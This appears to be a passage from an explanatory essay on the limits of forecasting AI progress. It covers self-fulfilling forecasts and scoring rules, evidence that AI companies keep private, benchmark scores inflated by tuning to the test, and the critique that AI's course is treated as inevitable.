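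Among perfect trackers, the event happens with whatever probability p is forecast, so R(p) = p and every forecast is self-consistent. If the leading forecaster always says 50 per cent, the event happens half the time, and if the forecaster always says zero, it never happens. Both forecasts match the outcomes on average, but the 50 per cent forecast gives no information about how any particular case will turn out. Perdomo proves that a forecast can pass every statistical test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

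Scoring forecasters for accuracy can reward them for publishing forecasts they know to be false. Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the true chance of an event 0.2 + 0.5p. The self-consistent forecast is then 0.4, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. Publishing 0 instead lowers the true chance to 0.2 and the expected penalty to 0.20. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) found scoring rules that nearly remove this incentive for yes-or-no questions, provided that forecasts have a limited effect on the outcome. They also proved that no such rules exist for questions with more than two possible outcomes, such as in which year AI will automate research.

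The AI Futures Project makes its forecast conditional on no major slowdown, so it doesn't have to predict whether governments or companies will cause one. Popper regarded conditional predictions as the normal kind in science. But a government deciding whether to intervene also needs to know how likely other governments and companies are to act.

### Hidden evidence and popular benchmarks

Even a forecaster who understood everyone's reactions would have incomplete evidence. AI companies keep many of their best models and much of their data private, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence. A six-month delay before outsiders see a model turns a one-year forecast into an eighteen-month one. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, with m = 6, that raises the typical error by 27 per cent. The true increase is probably larger, because the delay varies and companies choose which results to publish.

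Company insiders know more, but mostly about their own company, and they may have good reasons for secrecy. If the details that Anthropic redacted could help its rivals, publishing them would have made forecasts better informed but also sped up the progress being forecast.

Benchmarks have a related problem, which is that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Developers want high scores on well-known tests, so they train their models on similar problems. If this adds the same amount to every model's score, the trend is still right. But suppose scores rise by 15 points a year and 3 of those points come from extra tuning to the test. Real ability is then rising by only 12 points a year, and a forecaster who follows the scores will expect progress in four years that will actually take five.

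Tuning a model to a test can also lead to real progress, because problems that resemble the test may also resemble useful work. Forecasters have to estimate how much of each gain carries over to tasks that nobody trained for. A private test, such as Epoch AI's trial of models on its own work, can help. But it becomes less useful once developers learn what is in it, and outsiders cannot easily check it if it stays secret.

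### Treating AI's course as inevitable

A forecast that ignores people's choices can make an outcome seem inevitable. Fisher and Severini criticise this view in their 2025 history of predictions about AI. They argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree more about history than about the technology. To be confident of a transformation, someone has to believe that non-biological intelligence is possible, that long-run history is a good guide to the future, and that technical progress will stay exponential. Fisher and Severini do not think science can settle these questions.

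They trace the habit back to the American historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s turned the growth of coal production into a general law of acceleration. Adams predicted that the rate of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have made similar mistakes with other curves. In 2005, Theodore Modis fitted a logistic curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90 per cent.

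These questions are closer to being testable than Fisher and Severini say. They describe a singularity as a world in which new ideas overcome bottlenecks faster than new bottlenecks appear. For AI software, this roughly means that r, the returns to research, is above 1, and a company could measure r with the kind of experiment Cunningham and colleagues propose. METR's work at Anthropic has already replaced some of the older argument about history with data.

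Their argument about belief is stronger. If companies and governments think human-level AI is certain, each has a reason to get there first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if it ever becomes inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July letter, which suggests that some of those competitors now think people can choose the pace. Amodei argued in an earlier essay that stopping or substantially slowing AI was untenable, but by September 2026 he was calling for a slowdown. A forecaster who relied on his earlier view would have given that possibility very little weight.
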